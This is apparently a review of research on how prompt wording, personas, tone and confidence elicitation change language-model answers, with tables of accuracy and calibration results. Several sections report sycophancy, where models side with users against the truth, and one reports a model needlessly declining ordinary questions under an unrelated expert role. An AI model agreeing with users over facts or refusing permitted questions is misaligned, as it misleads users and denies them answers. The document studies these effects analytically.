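| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

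On satisfiability problems, the review corrected many wrong answers and made almost no right answers wrong. Every model's accuracy also rose on the exam, but four of the five models changed more than half of their initially right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 11.0% right before the review and lost more than three quarters of those right answers.

The exam gains are therefore poor evidence that models can recognise their mistakes. If each question has five options, guessing would score 20%, and a model that starts at 11% could gain by changing its answers at random. The review prompts also differed between the tasks. For the exam, Stav and colleagues asked for a separate critique before the revision, but for satisfiability they asked directly for a revised answer. Asking for a critique may have caused some of the spoiled exam answers.

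Results on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, also suggest that self-correction helps more when a model can check its answer. Two LLM judges rated how easily a model could verify an answer to each task, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction. Tasks that were hard to verify and required little reasoning, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss. Models can also revise too much when no answer is clearly right. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

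### Confidence under different wordings

A model can also judge its answer without revising it. In one form of self-verification, called P(True), a program asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". With verbalised confidence, the model states its confidence in the reply, so the program needs only the text.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much such confidence changes with the prompt. They used eleven models and four sets of factual questions. For N questions,

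robustness = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ SD(confidence for question i across prompts)

where confidence runs from 0 to 1. A robustness of 1 means that confidence never changes.

The first test used ten versions of the prompt that asks for the answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The robustness of verbalised confidence was 0.986, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. The second test used seven versions of the request for confidence. These asked for a number from 0 to 1, from 0 to 10 or as a percentage, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Robustness fell to 0.913, a standard deviation of 8.7 points. A model that stated 100% under six of the versions and about 75% under the seventh would have that spread.

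The difference makes sense because changing the answer prompt doesn't change the later request for confidence. Some of the larger spread comes from converting phrases to numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "Almost Certain" as 95%, so a model that always gave the highest rating would still have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points across the seven versions.

The figure of 0.986 covers only prompts that produced an answer with the same meaning as the default prompt's answer. This filter is sensible for isolating changes in confidence, since a different answer may deserve a different confidence. But only 64% of the prompts passed it on PopQA, a question set that includes many little-known people and works. High robustness therefore does not mean that a user who rewords a prompt will get the same answer.

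There were also some extreme cases that the average does not show. When asked which element with the symbol Ti takes its name from figures in Greek mythology, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten prompts, but stated a confidence of 100% under five of them and 0% under the other five.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, later updated with experiments from August 2026) reports a smaller test on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 100 factual questions, Kale asked the models either to rate their confidence or to accompany the answer with a confidence score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web.

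These correlations show that both wordings tend to produce high confidence on the same questions, but not that the scores match. If one wording always produced a score 0.2 lower than the other, the correlation would still be 1. Kale's results are therefore not directly comparable with the robustness figures, which would reflect such a shift. Consistency is also easier to achieve across two very similar wordings than across seven that include different scales and phrases.

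### Stable confidence and calibrated confidence

A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A program puts answers with similar confidence into groups B₁ to B_M and calculates

calibration error = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |accuracy in Bₘ − average confidence in Bₘ|

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model states 95% for every answer under every prompt but gets only 34% of them right. Its robustness is a perfect 1, but its calibration error is 0.61.

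Xia and colleagues found something close to this on PopQA. The table gives averages over their models. "Ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Verbalised: robustness | Calibration error | Ranking | P(True): robustness | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
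| TriviaQA | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| PopQA | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Verbalised confidence was almost equally stable on all four datasets, but its calibration error ranged from 0.15 to 0.61. P(True) was less stable but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. High stability can be a sign that the numbers carry little information. When Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, verbalised confidence hardly differed between answers with different meanings, although usually at most one of them could be right.

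Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful confidence either. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The detection scores that mainly track consistency have a related weakness, since they can be high when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

Web search worsened calibration in Kale's tests but had little effect on stability. With search, the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the correlations between the two wordings barely changed. Accuracy improved, from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5.

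Kale attributes the worse calibration to overconfidence, which can explain only part of it. If a model is overconfident in every group, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. At 90.7% accuracy, even a model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of only 0.093. GPT-5 must therefore have been underconfident on some questions, unless the calibration and accuracy figures cover different sets of questions.

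### Who appears to have given the answer

Stated confidence also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) showed six open models the same MMLU answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points.

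The two prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. For example, one asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct, and the other asked about "the answer". The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of position and wording.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. But that test probably overstates the benefit. The models had to rate all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers they rated were wrong, and almost any reduction in confidence would improve calibration. The models were overconfident in both formats. Their average ratings for the four options totaled 198% to 315% when the options appeared as their own replies, and 135% to 243% when they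 appeared in the user's message. Calibration error also fell by 0.06 to 0.18 on open-ended MMLU questions, so the four-option design does not explain the whole effect.

The change would hurt a model that is already underconfident. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence in its first answers to the trivia questions averaged about 28%, although 59% of those answers were right.

Tran also measured how confidence changed after each follow-up message. The table shows these changes in percentage points for verbalised confidence, P(True) and likelihood, a score based on the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

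| Follow-up message | Accuracy | Verbalised | P(True) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −2.5 | −10 | +1 | +14 |
| Says the answer is right | −3.0 | −10 | 0 | +14 |
| Disputes the answer and names a wrong one | −15.0 | −17 | −26 | +2 |
| Disputes the answer and names the right one | +25.0 | −15 | 0 | +9 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, verbalised confidence fell after every message, even when accuracy rose by 25 points. Likelihood rose even when accuracy fell, perhaps because a model can easily repeat an answer already in the conversation. P(True) fell sharply only when the user argued for a wrong answer. The other models Tran checked did not show this exact pattern. In Phi-4, for example, verbalised confidence rose after all four messages. But the measures disagreed with one another in those models too.

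When a user argues for a wrong answer, a model can seem better or worse calibrated depending on how its confidence is measured. After such arguments, the calibration error of verbalised confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of likelihood rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The fall was hardly an improvement, because average stated confidence dropped to about 10% while 44% of the answers were right. The gap between average stated confidence and accuracy was slightly wider than before.

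## Instructions, personas and tone

Telling a language model that it is an expert does not reliably make its answers more accurate, and irrelevant details such as a name can make them less accurate. Roles and tone have a clearer effect on whether a model agrees with the user and whether it answers at all. A changed answer can be a fault if the new wording leaves the request the same, but it can also mean the model followed an instruction to do something different.

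| Guidance | Example | Does it change the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Be accurate." | No, any factual question already asks for the right answer |
| Abstaining | "If you do not know, say so." | Yes, it allows a new kind of reply |
| Brevity | "Be brief." | Yes, but only the form of the reply |
| Expert role | "You are an expert in physics." | No, though it may hint at the topic |
| Low-knowledge role | "You are a young child." | Yes, it invites mistakes |
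| Politeness or hostility | "Please", or an insult | No |
| Leading tone | "It was 1989, right?" | The facts stay the same, but it adds the user's opinion |

User pressure and synonyms can change a model's answer for different reasons. If "begin" and "start" lead to different dates, the answer depends on a difference that carries no information. A model that drops a correct date because the user prefers another is giving too much weight to real information about the user. A model's answers could therefore stay the same across synonyms and still change under pressure.

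General encouragement probably does little, since the opening lines that Hua and colleagues added to SimpleQA questions hardly moved average accuracy.

### Expert roles

In their developer guides, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest assigning the model a role. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves factual accuracy in *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond and 300 on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt, at a temperature of 1. Of the twelve prompts, one assigned no role, eight assigned expert roles, and the other three assigned the roles of a layperson, a young child and a toddler who believes the moon is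 made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles significantly helped only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 percentage points when given the role of an engineering expert. Basil and colleagues also count nine significant drops.

The only significant gain on GPQA Diamond came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be a young child, which raised its accuracy by 9.8 points. With dozens of comparisons, this gain may well be due to chance. Low-knowledge roles more often lowered accuracy. All three did so for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role did so for GPT-4o. A model that answers like a poorly informed toddler is following the prompt, so these drops are hardly failures.

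Basil and colleagues' confidence intervals for the two gains extend about six or seven points in each direction, so their experiment is better evidence against large gains from expert roles than against gains of two or three points.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, from 2B to 72B parameters, on far more questions, with 21,575 in 27 tasks. The tasks came from TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench, a collection of varied reasoning tests. Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks with one type of role. With the narrowest roles, Gemma-2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

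Some of the gains may come from hints in the role descriptions. For one set of roles, Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a model write a suitable expert for each question, at three levels of detail. A question about ancient Crete might get an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization. One maths problem produced an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which reveals the problem's topic. On average, only the two more detailed levels raised accuracy significantly, while broad experts and fixed ones, such as "an expert in biology", did not. The fixed roles are closest to those in the Wharton experiment, so the two sets of results largely agree. The gains were small, at 0.8 points for each extra level of detail.

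### Do roles damage factual recall?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested twelve roles, each in up to three lengths, mostly on models with seven or eight billion parameters. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. But a "Safety Monitor" role raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

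Hu and colleagues conclude that roles strengthen behaviour learned in the later stages of training, such as tone, format and refusals, but damage recall of facts from the original training text. They suggest that a role shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. The table gives their MMLU accuracy results for five models, in per cent. The two R1 models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

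| Model | No role | Matching expert | Average over all twelve roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Every model's accuracy fell, but the largest drops probably don't reflect lost knowledge. With matching expert personas, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social sciences, but only from 74.2% to 68.0% on the mixed category "other". Random guessing would score about 25%. Llama more likely chose the same letter nearly every time or replied in a form that the scoring program could not read.

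Assigning a role can also worsen the reasoning in a model's written answers. Without a role, Mistral-7B correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When given the role of a maths expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one. With expert roles matched to the task, its average score for written maths answers fell from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10, and its average over eight kinds of task fell from 8.74 to 7.16. Other models did not show this overall decline. Qwen2.5-7B's average barely changed, from 7.56 to 7.53, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 7.23 to 7.46.

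The rise in refusals is a different kind of result, because caution is part of the Safety Monitor role. The rise also depends on the model's earlier training. The two R1 models refused almost none of the harmful requests under any role.

### Names, favourite colours and insults

Irrelevant details in a persona can change a model's accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested twelve names, with prompts such as "Your name is Gustavo", and six favourite colours. These details had a significant effect on between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drop in accuracy was almost 30 points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

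Those rates use the worst name or colour for each task, which makes chance effects more likely. Suppose that no name matters and that each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop. If the comparisons are independent,

chance of at least one significant drop = 1 − 0.975ᵏ

This is 26% for twelve names and 14% for six colours. Unless the significance test corrects for choosing the worst case, chance could explain the lowest rates, but not 59%. Irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average, which choosing the worst case cannot explain. Some of the lost answers may still have been right, because a program used fixed text patterns to extract them from the replies.

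Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made an even smaller change by adding one word to the end of a question. The word was polite ("kindly"), random ("banana") or an insult at one of three levels of toxicity. They used 300 questions each from ARC-Easy, GSM8K and MMLU, first limiting replies to a single token and then allowing any length. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "insult" refers to the most toxic words.

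| Model | One token: no word | Polite | Random | Insult | Free reply: no word | Random | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 | 39.1 | 38.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 38.2 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
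| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Hostility does not seem to be the main cause of the drops in accuracy, although the first version of the paper was titled *Toxic HallucinAItions*. With one-token replies, random words lowered accuracy more than the strongest insults did in six of the seven models, and by about the same amount in Gemma-2. Shimgekar and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily with toxicity in four models, so an insult may matter somewhat more than milder language. Refusals stayed below 2.2%, too few to explain the drops.

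Most of the effect disappeared when the models could write freely. Only four of the 35 comparisons with the unaltered question were then significant, and none involved a polite word. This is consistent with the earlier Wharton result that "Please" and "I order you" changed some individual answers a lot but barely affected the average.

Shimgekar and colleagues also examined the internal components of three small models and found that added words increased the activity of "variant" components relative to "core" ones. They defined variant components as those whose activity varied most between the added words, so a strong response to such words is partly built into the definition.

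### Leading questions and sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the cost of truth or independent judgement. Measuring how much it depends on the prompt requires knowing how often answers change when the user adds no pressure. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 40 statements, using five neutral wordings of the question. Answers differed 7.00% of the time between two wordings and 4.17% of the time between two runs of the same wording, so neutral rewording added only about three percentage points.

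Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions, one neutral and seven with an added cue such as confidence, distress, a wish for reassurance or a request for independent judgement. One dataset consists of statements that assume something without evidence, for instance that a partner who ignores someone must be taking that person for granted. Another contains posts from a Reddit forum by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. A response counts as sycophantic if it agrees with the statement or sides with the poster.

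If s of the eight versions lead to a sycophantic answer, the sensitivity for that item is the share of pairs of versions that disagree:

sensitivity = s(8 − s)/28

If one version out of eight differs from the other seven, the value is 0.25. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234 on the statements, and Qwen3 14B averaged 0.118 on the Reddit posts.

Huang and colleagues also reworded the cues in a smaller check. The table shows how much each cue changed the rate of sycophantic answers, in percentage points, first for the original wording and then for the average of two paraphrases.

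| Cue | Statements | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4, +19.8 | +15.3, +14.2 |
| Describes distress | −0.8, +1.4 | +5.2, +6.1 |
| Asks for independent judgement | −19.6, −18.2 | −4.2, −2.9 |

Adding a request for reassurance had a large effect, while rewording that request changed the effect by less than three points. This is good evidence that the models reacted to what the user wanted rather than to particular wording. The result is less informative about factual reliability, because most of these situations have no single correct answer.

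Comparisons between studies are less helpful. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes judgements of Reddit posts as fairly stable because about four of five neutral wordings typically led to the same verdict. When one verdict in five differs, four of the ten possible pairs disagree. This is a higher rate than Huang and colleagues found with social pressure, but differences in models, settings and answer formats could easily explain the gap.

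### Yes-or-no questions

In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) compared four changes to yes-or-no questions: synonyms, antonyms, agreement-seeking phrases and stronger versions of those phrases. Many models answered "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms made their answers especially inconsistent. An antonym usually reverses the right answer, so a model that says yes to both "Is the shop open?" and "Is the shop closed?" contradicts itself. The researchers found signs of some of these tendencies in models that had received only their initial training, which suggests that later training on human preferences is not the sole cause.

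Such contradictions can be common in answers to legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, with nine versions of each question. Some versions reversed the answer options or added a negation. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgement in every version. Like ambiguity, this measure counts a combination as inconsistent if the judgement changes even once.

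Models do not always agree when a question seeks agreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were biased towards "no" when asked whether they agreed. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, points out that the experiment could not separate disagreement from a preference for the word "no". Parikh therefore asked 106 models about both options in 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each question had three versions: a neutral one, one with "right?" and one with "maybe?". The table gives the average percentage of replies that agreed.

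| Neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| Luna or Willow: is Luna the better choice? | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Models agreed more with hesitant users than with confident ones under all three wordings. Part of the gap arises because a final "maybe?" can make the user seem to ask only about a possibility, and a model can agree that either name might be the better one. For "I should go with Luna", which is less naturally read that way, the gap was smaller but still 20.6 points.

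With the first wording, older models tended to agree slightly more after "right?" than after the neutral question, while newer ones agreed less. This might help explain why studies of different models disagree about agreement-seeking phrases. But the newer models were still susceptible to other pressure. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points and the stated preference raised it by 48.

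Each model reacted to this form of pressure in almost the same way when "correct?" replaced "right?", with a correlation of 0.89. The experiment cannot show whether the models would abandon a known fact, because neither cat name is correct. Each reply also had to be "Yes" or "No", so a "No" could be a refusal to choose.

### Permission to abstain

An instruction such as "say if you do not know" turns some answers into refusals, and it matters which ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. The table compares two ways an instruction could make it decline 440 of the questions.

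| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% |
| Declines mostly when wrong | 320 | 240 | 440 | 57% |
| Declines at random | 224 | 336 | 440 | 40% |

Both kinds of caution reduce the number of false answers, but only selective caution makes the remaining answers more likely to be correct. Selective caution requires the model to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and its stated confidence is often a poor guide to the difference.

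The right amount of caution depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs c, an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 3 it is 75%. "If you are not certain" suggests a higher threshold than "if you have no idea", so replacing one with the other changes the request.

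A score that counts only right answers can miss a large shift between wrong answers and refusals. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen 3 models caused such a shift on SimpleQA, and an instruction to abstain could do the same.

Assigning a role can cause a model to refuse questions even when the prompt doesn't mention refusals. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role from an unrelated field, it declined an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question (42%), usually saying that it lacked the expertise. If a model that is normally right 70% of the time declined 42% of questions at random, its accuracy would fall to about 40% without any loss of knowledge.

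Wording that pressures a model to answer can make it less reliable. *Tone Matters* (2026) tested three image-reading models on questions whose answers were not in the image. Even mildly directive wording made the models invent answers much more often instead of refusing, but the most coercive wording sometimes brought refusals back.

### Requests to be brief

A request for a short answer can remove the reasoning that leads to the correct fact. Shimgekar and colleagues tested an extreme case, though they cut off the replies instead of asking for short ones. With no added word, GPT-5-nano scored 64.7% when limited to one token and 76.2% when it could write freely. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 59.1% to 79.4%.

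Most of GPT-5-nano's gain must have come from the science and general-knowledge questions. It already scored 94.8% on GSM8K's arithmetic questions with one token, so even a perfect score there would have added less than two points to its average. Some of the gain may also reflect answers that did not begin with the expected word. Longer replies are not always more accurate, since Gemma-2 2B's score fell from 24.4% to 13.3% when it could write freely.

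## Why a prompt that works in one domain may fail in another

Developers usually choose a prompt by testing several on labelled questions and keeping the best. Much of that prompt's advantage can disappear when they change the subject or the model. The evidence is clearest for example order. Instructions carry over better, and some help models they were not tuned for. Studies in medicine, biology and African languages mostly measure how much wording matters within a domain, rather than whether a prompt that works in one domain also works in another.

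### The argument step by step

1. Reading a prompt does not reveal how well it will work, so developers test candidates on a development set, a group of labelled questions that they keep separate from the final test.
2. The development set usually covers one domain, and the developers usually run one model.
3. The winning prompt may therefore owe its lead to that domain or that model.
4. A new domain often has few labelled questions, so repeating the test there is difficult.

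The first step is hard to dispute. Lu and colleagues, for example, looked for a feature that good orderings share and found none.

A simple model gives an idea of how much of a lead to expect elsewhere. Suppose that a prompt's lead over the average candidate on the development set is

M = G + D + L

where G is an advantage in any domain, D is an advantage only in this domain, and L is luck with these particular questions. If the three vary independently across candidates and follow bell curves, then

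expected lead in a new domain = M · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(D) + Var(L))

For example, let G have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and D and L two points each. A prompt that leads by six points on the development set would lead by an average of 3.3 points on new questions from the same domain, but by 0.7 points in a new domain. The same calculation applies to a change of model if D is instead an advantage specific to one model.

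A tuned prompt may still do well on unseen questions from its original domain while getting worse on harder or related tasks. *TextReg* (2026) calls this "prompt distributional overfitting". It often happens when an optimising program lengthens the prompt with narrow instructions that fit only a few examples.

With a small development set, luck can hide real differences between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared sets of prompts for a group of models that check whether evidence supports a claim. Two sets each scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples, but their scores on 120 other examples differed by 8.34 points, or ten examples. The better set also led to correct answers on every example that the other set did, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. On 24 examples, a gap of that size would be only two answers.

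### The labels behind a few-shot prompt

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that it is misleading to say a prompt with five demonstrations needs only five labelled examples if developers used many others to choose its wording. They call this "tuned" few-shot learning and say it should be compared with methods that train on the same total number of examples. By this definition, the GPT-3 results were tuned, because Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to improve accuracy on a validation set.

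To find out what happens without the extra labels, Perez and colleagues used LAMA, the fact-completion test, with nine models of up to 175B parameters. For each of 41 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, they had about twelve templates to choose from and only five labelled examples. One selection method was cross-validation, which uses four examples as demonstrations, checks the probability of the right answer to the fifth, and repeats this for each example:

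loss of a template = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other four examples)

The chosen template had the lowest loss averaged over all 120 orderings of the five examples. Averaging prevented a lucky ordering from determining the result.

Templates chosen by cross-validation did only slightly better than random ones. They closed 20% to 40% of the gap between the average template and the best, and remained five to seven points below the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average template only about 56% of the time. With GPT-3 175B, it found the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. A second selection method gave similar results.

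The gap to the best template is probably somewhat inflated, because Perez and colleagues appear to have chosen that template using the same test questions on which they report its score. But the experiment still supports the last step of the argument, since a developer with five labels can do little better than guess. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also describes measured performance as a potentially unreliable guide when labels are scarce. More labels reduce the problem. When Li and colleagues chose the order of demonstrations, results levelled off at about 250 development questions.

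### Moving an ordering to another dataset or model

Li and colleagues also tested whether an ordering that works well on one mathematics benchmark works well on another. For nine open models, they found the ordering that did best on GSM8K's development questions and used it on MATH, then did the reverse. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Tested on | Average ordering | Ordering chosen on the other benchmark | Best ordering for this benchmark |
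|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| MATH | 14.8 | 14.5 | 18.8 |

The advantage of about four points vanished completely. On GSM8K, the borrowed ordering scored within half a point of the average for every model.

This outcome was almost inevitable, however, because each ordering is a fixed shuffle of an alphabetical list, and the demonstrations in that list change with the benchmark. A maths problem's place in the list depends on its opening words, which have little to do with its content, so there is no reason to expect a shuffle that helps with one set of problems to help with another. The result shows that no sequence of positions is good in itself, but a test that also moved the demonstrations to the new benchmark would reveal more about whole prompts.

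Some of the scores are also hard to explain. The 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 16.6% on GSM8K in the transfer test, but 68.3% on the same benchmark in another experiment by Li and colleagues. Replies that the scoring program could not parse may have affected the transfer test.

Lu and colleagues provide a better test of changing the model, because they used the same four film-review sentences throughout. One ordering of these sentences scored 88.7% with the 1.5B version of GPT-2 but 51.6%, close to chance, with the 0.8B version. Across all 24 orderings, scores with one model barely predicted scores with another. The rank correlation between GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B was 0.05.

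That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-3 175B's accuracy barely varied on this task, so there was little difference between good and bad orderings to predict. The comparisons among smaller models are more convincing because their scores differed by tens of points.

### Moving tuned instructions to another model

Optimising programs rewrite a prompt's instructions, select its demonstrations and keep whatever scores best. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six such programs on eight models with 559 chess puzzles and tested the resulting prompts on 559 others. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven models to the other seven.

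Of these 49 transfers, 31 raised average accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. A large gain on one model did not predict success on others. Tuning helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite most, by up to 7.6 points on average, but the prompt selected for it made five of the other seven models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, which picks from a list of moves instead of writing text, improved all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that the best of the six programs reached when tuning for DeepSeek directly. Many of the other changes were small, and Lesort and colleagues selected the prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles, so the exact counts matter less than the variety of results.

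The same study tested whether prompts tuned on chess puzzles also helped models play chess games. Three models used their tuned prompts to play up to ten moves per game against a chess engine, starting three times from each of ten positions. The average quality of their moves did not improve significantly, but it varied so much between runs that a real gain could have gone undetected. Qwen3.8 27B lost by checkmate in 14 of 30 games with the original prompt and in nine of 30 with the tuned one. That difference could be chance or a modest improvement.

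Results on other tasks are also mixed. *APO-DD* (2026), a study of untangling overlapping conversations, tuned two kinds of prompt for Qwen3.5-9B and used them on Gemma-4-12B. One kind did at least as well as the starting prompt, but the other usually did worse, although it had consistently helped Qwen. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a prompt tuned for a different model left 90.4% of answers unchanged on average, across 400 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Such prompts may often do little good or harm.

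Other evidence goes against the argument. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports how prompts tuned on three other image-reading models performed on Qwen3.5-4B. Averaged over eight benchmarks, five of them medical, each prompt scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than one that a competing program had tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself. Each scored below the 75.0% that the program that produced them reached by tuning on Qwen3.5-4B directly, but within four points of it. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened demonstrations from Gemma-2 9B worked on five other models with an average accuracy of 96.7%. They transferred less well when the researchers shortened them further.

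One plausible explanation for the mixed results is that only some parts of a tuned prompt carry over to other models. A clear description of the task may help any model, while an instruction that corrects one model's tendencies may be useless or distracting to another.

### Medicine

If prompts fail because the domain is unfamiliar to a general model, a model trained in that domain might be steadier. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) compared two general models with three medical ones on 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. In one condition, a program replaced medical terms with synonyms. In another, it changed the structure or phrasing of the question. The table shows the results for the original and restructured questions. A valid reply is one that the study could use, and similarity measures how close the reply is in meaning to the reference answer.

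| Model | Training | Valid replies (%), original | Restructured | Similarity (out of 100), original | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | general | 99.2 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3 | general | 99.4 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| BioLlama3 | medical | 99.1 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 85.2 |
| ClinicalBERT | medical | 99.0 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| BioBERT | medical | 98.1 | 93.4 | 87.1 | 79.1 |

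The medical models were no steadier than the general ones. The share of valid replies fell by about five points in both groups, and similarity fell further in the medical models. Alkaeed calls BioLlama3 the most robust, but its similarity score fell the most. It had the highest score on a second similarity measure, but that score also fell by as much as any other model's.

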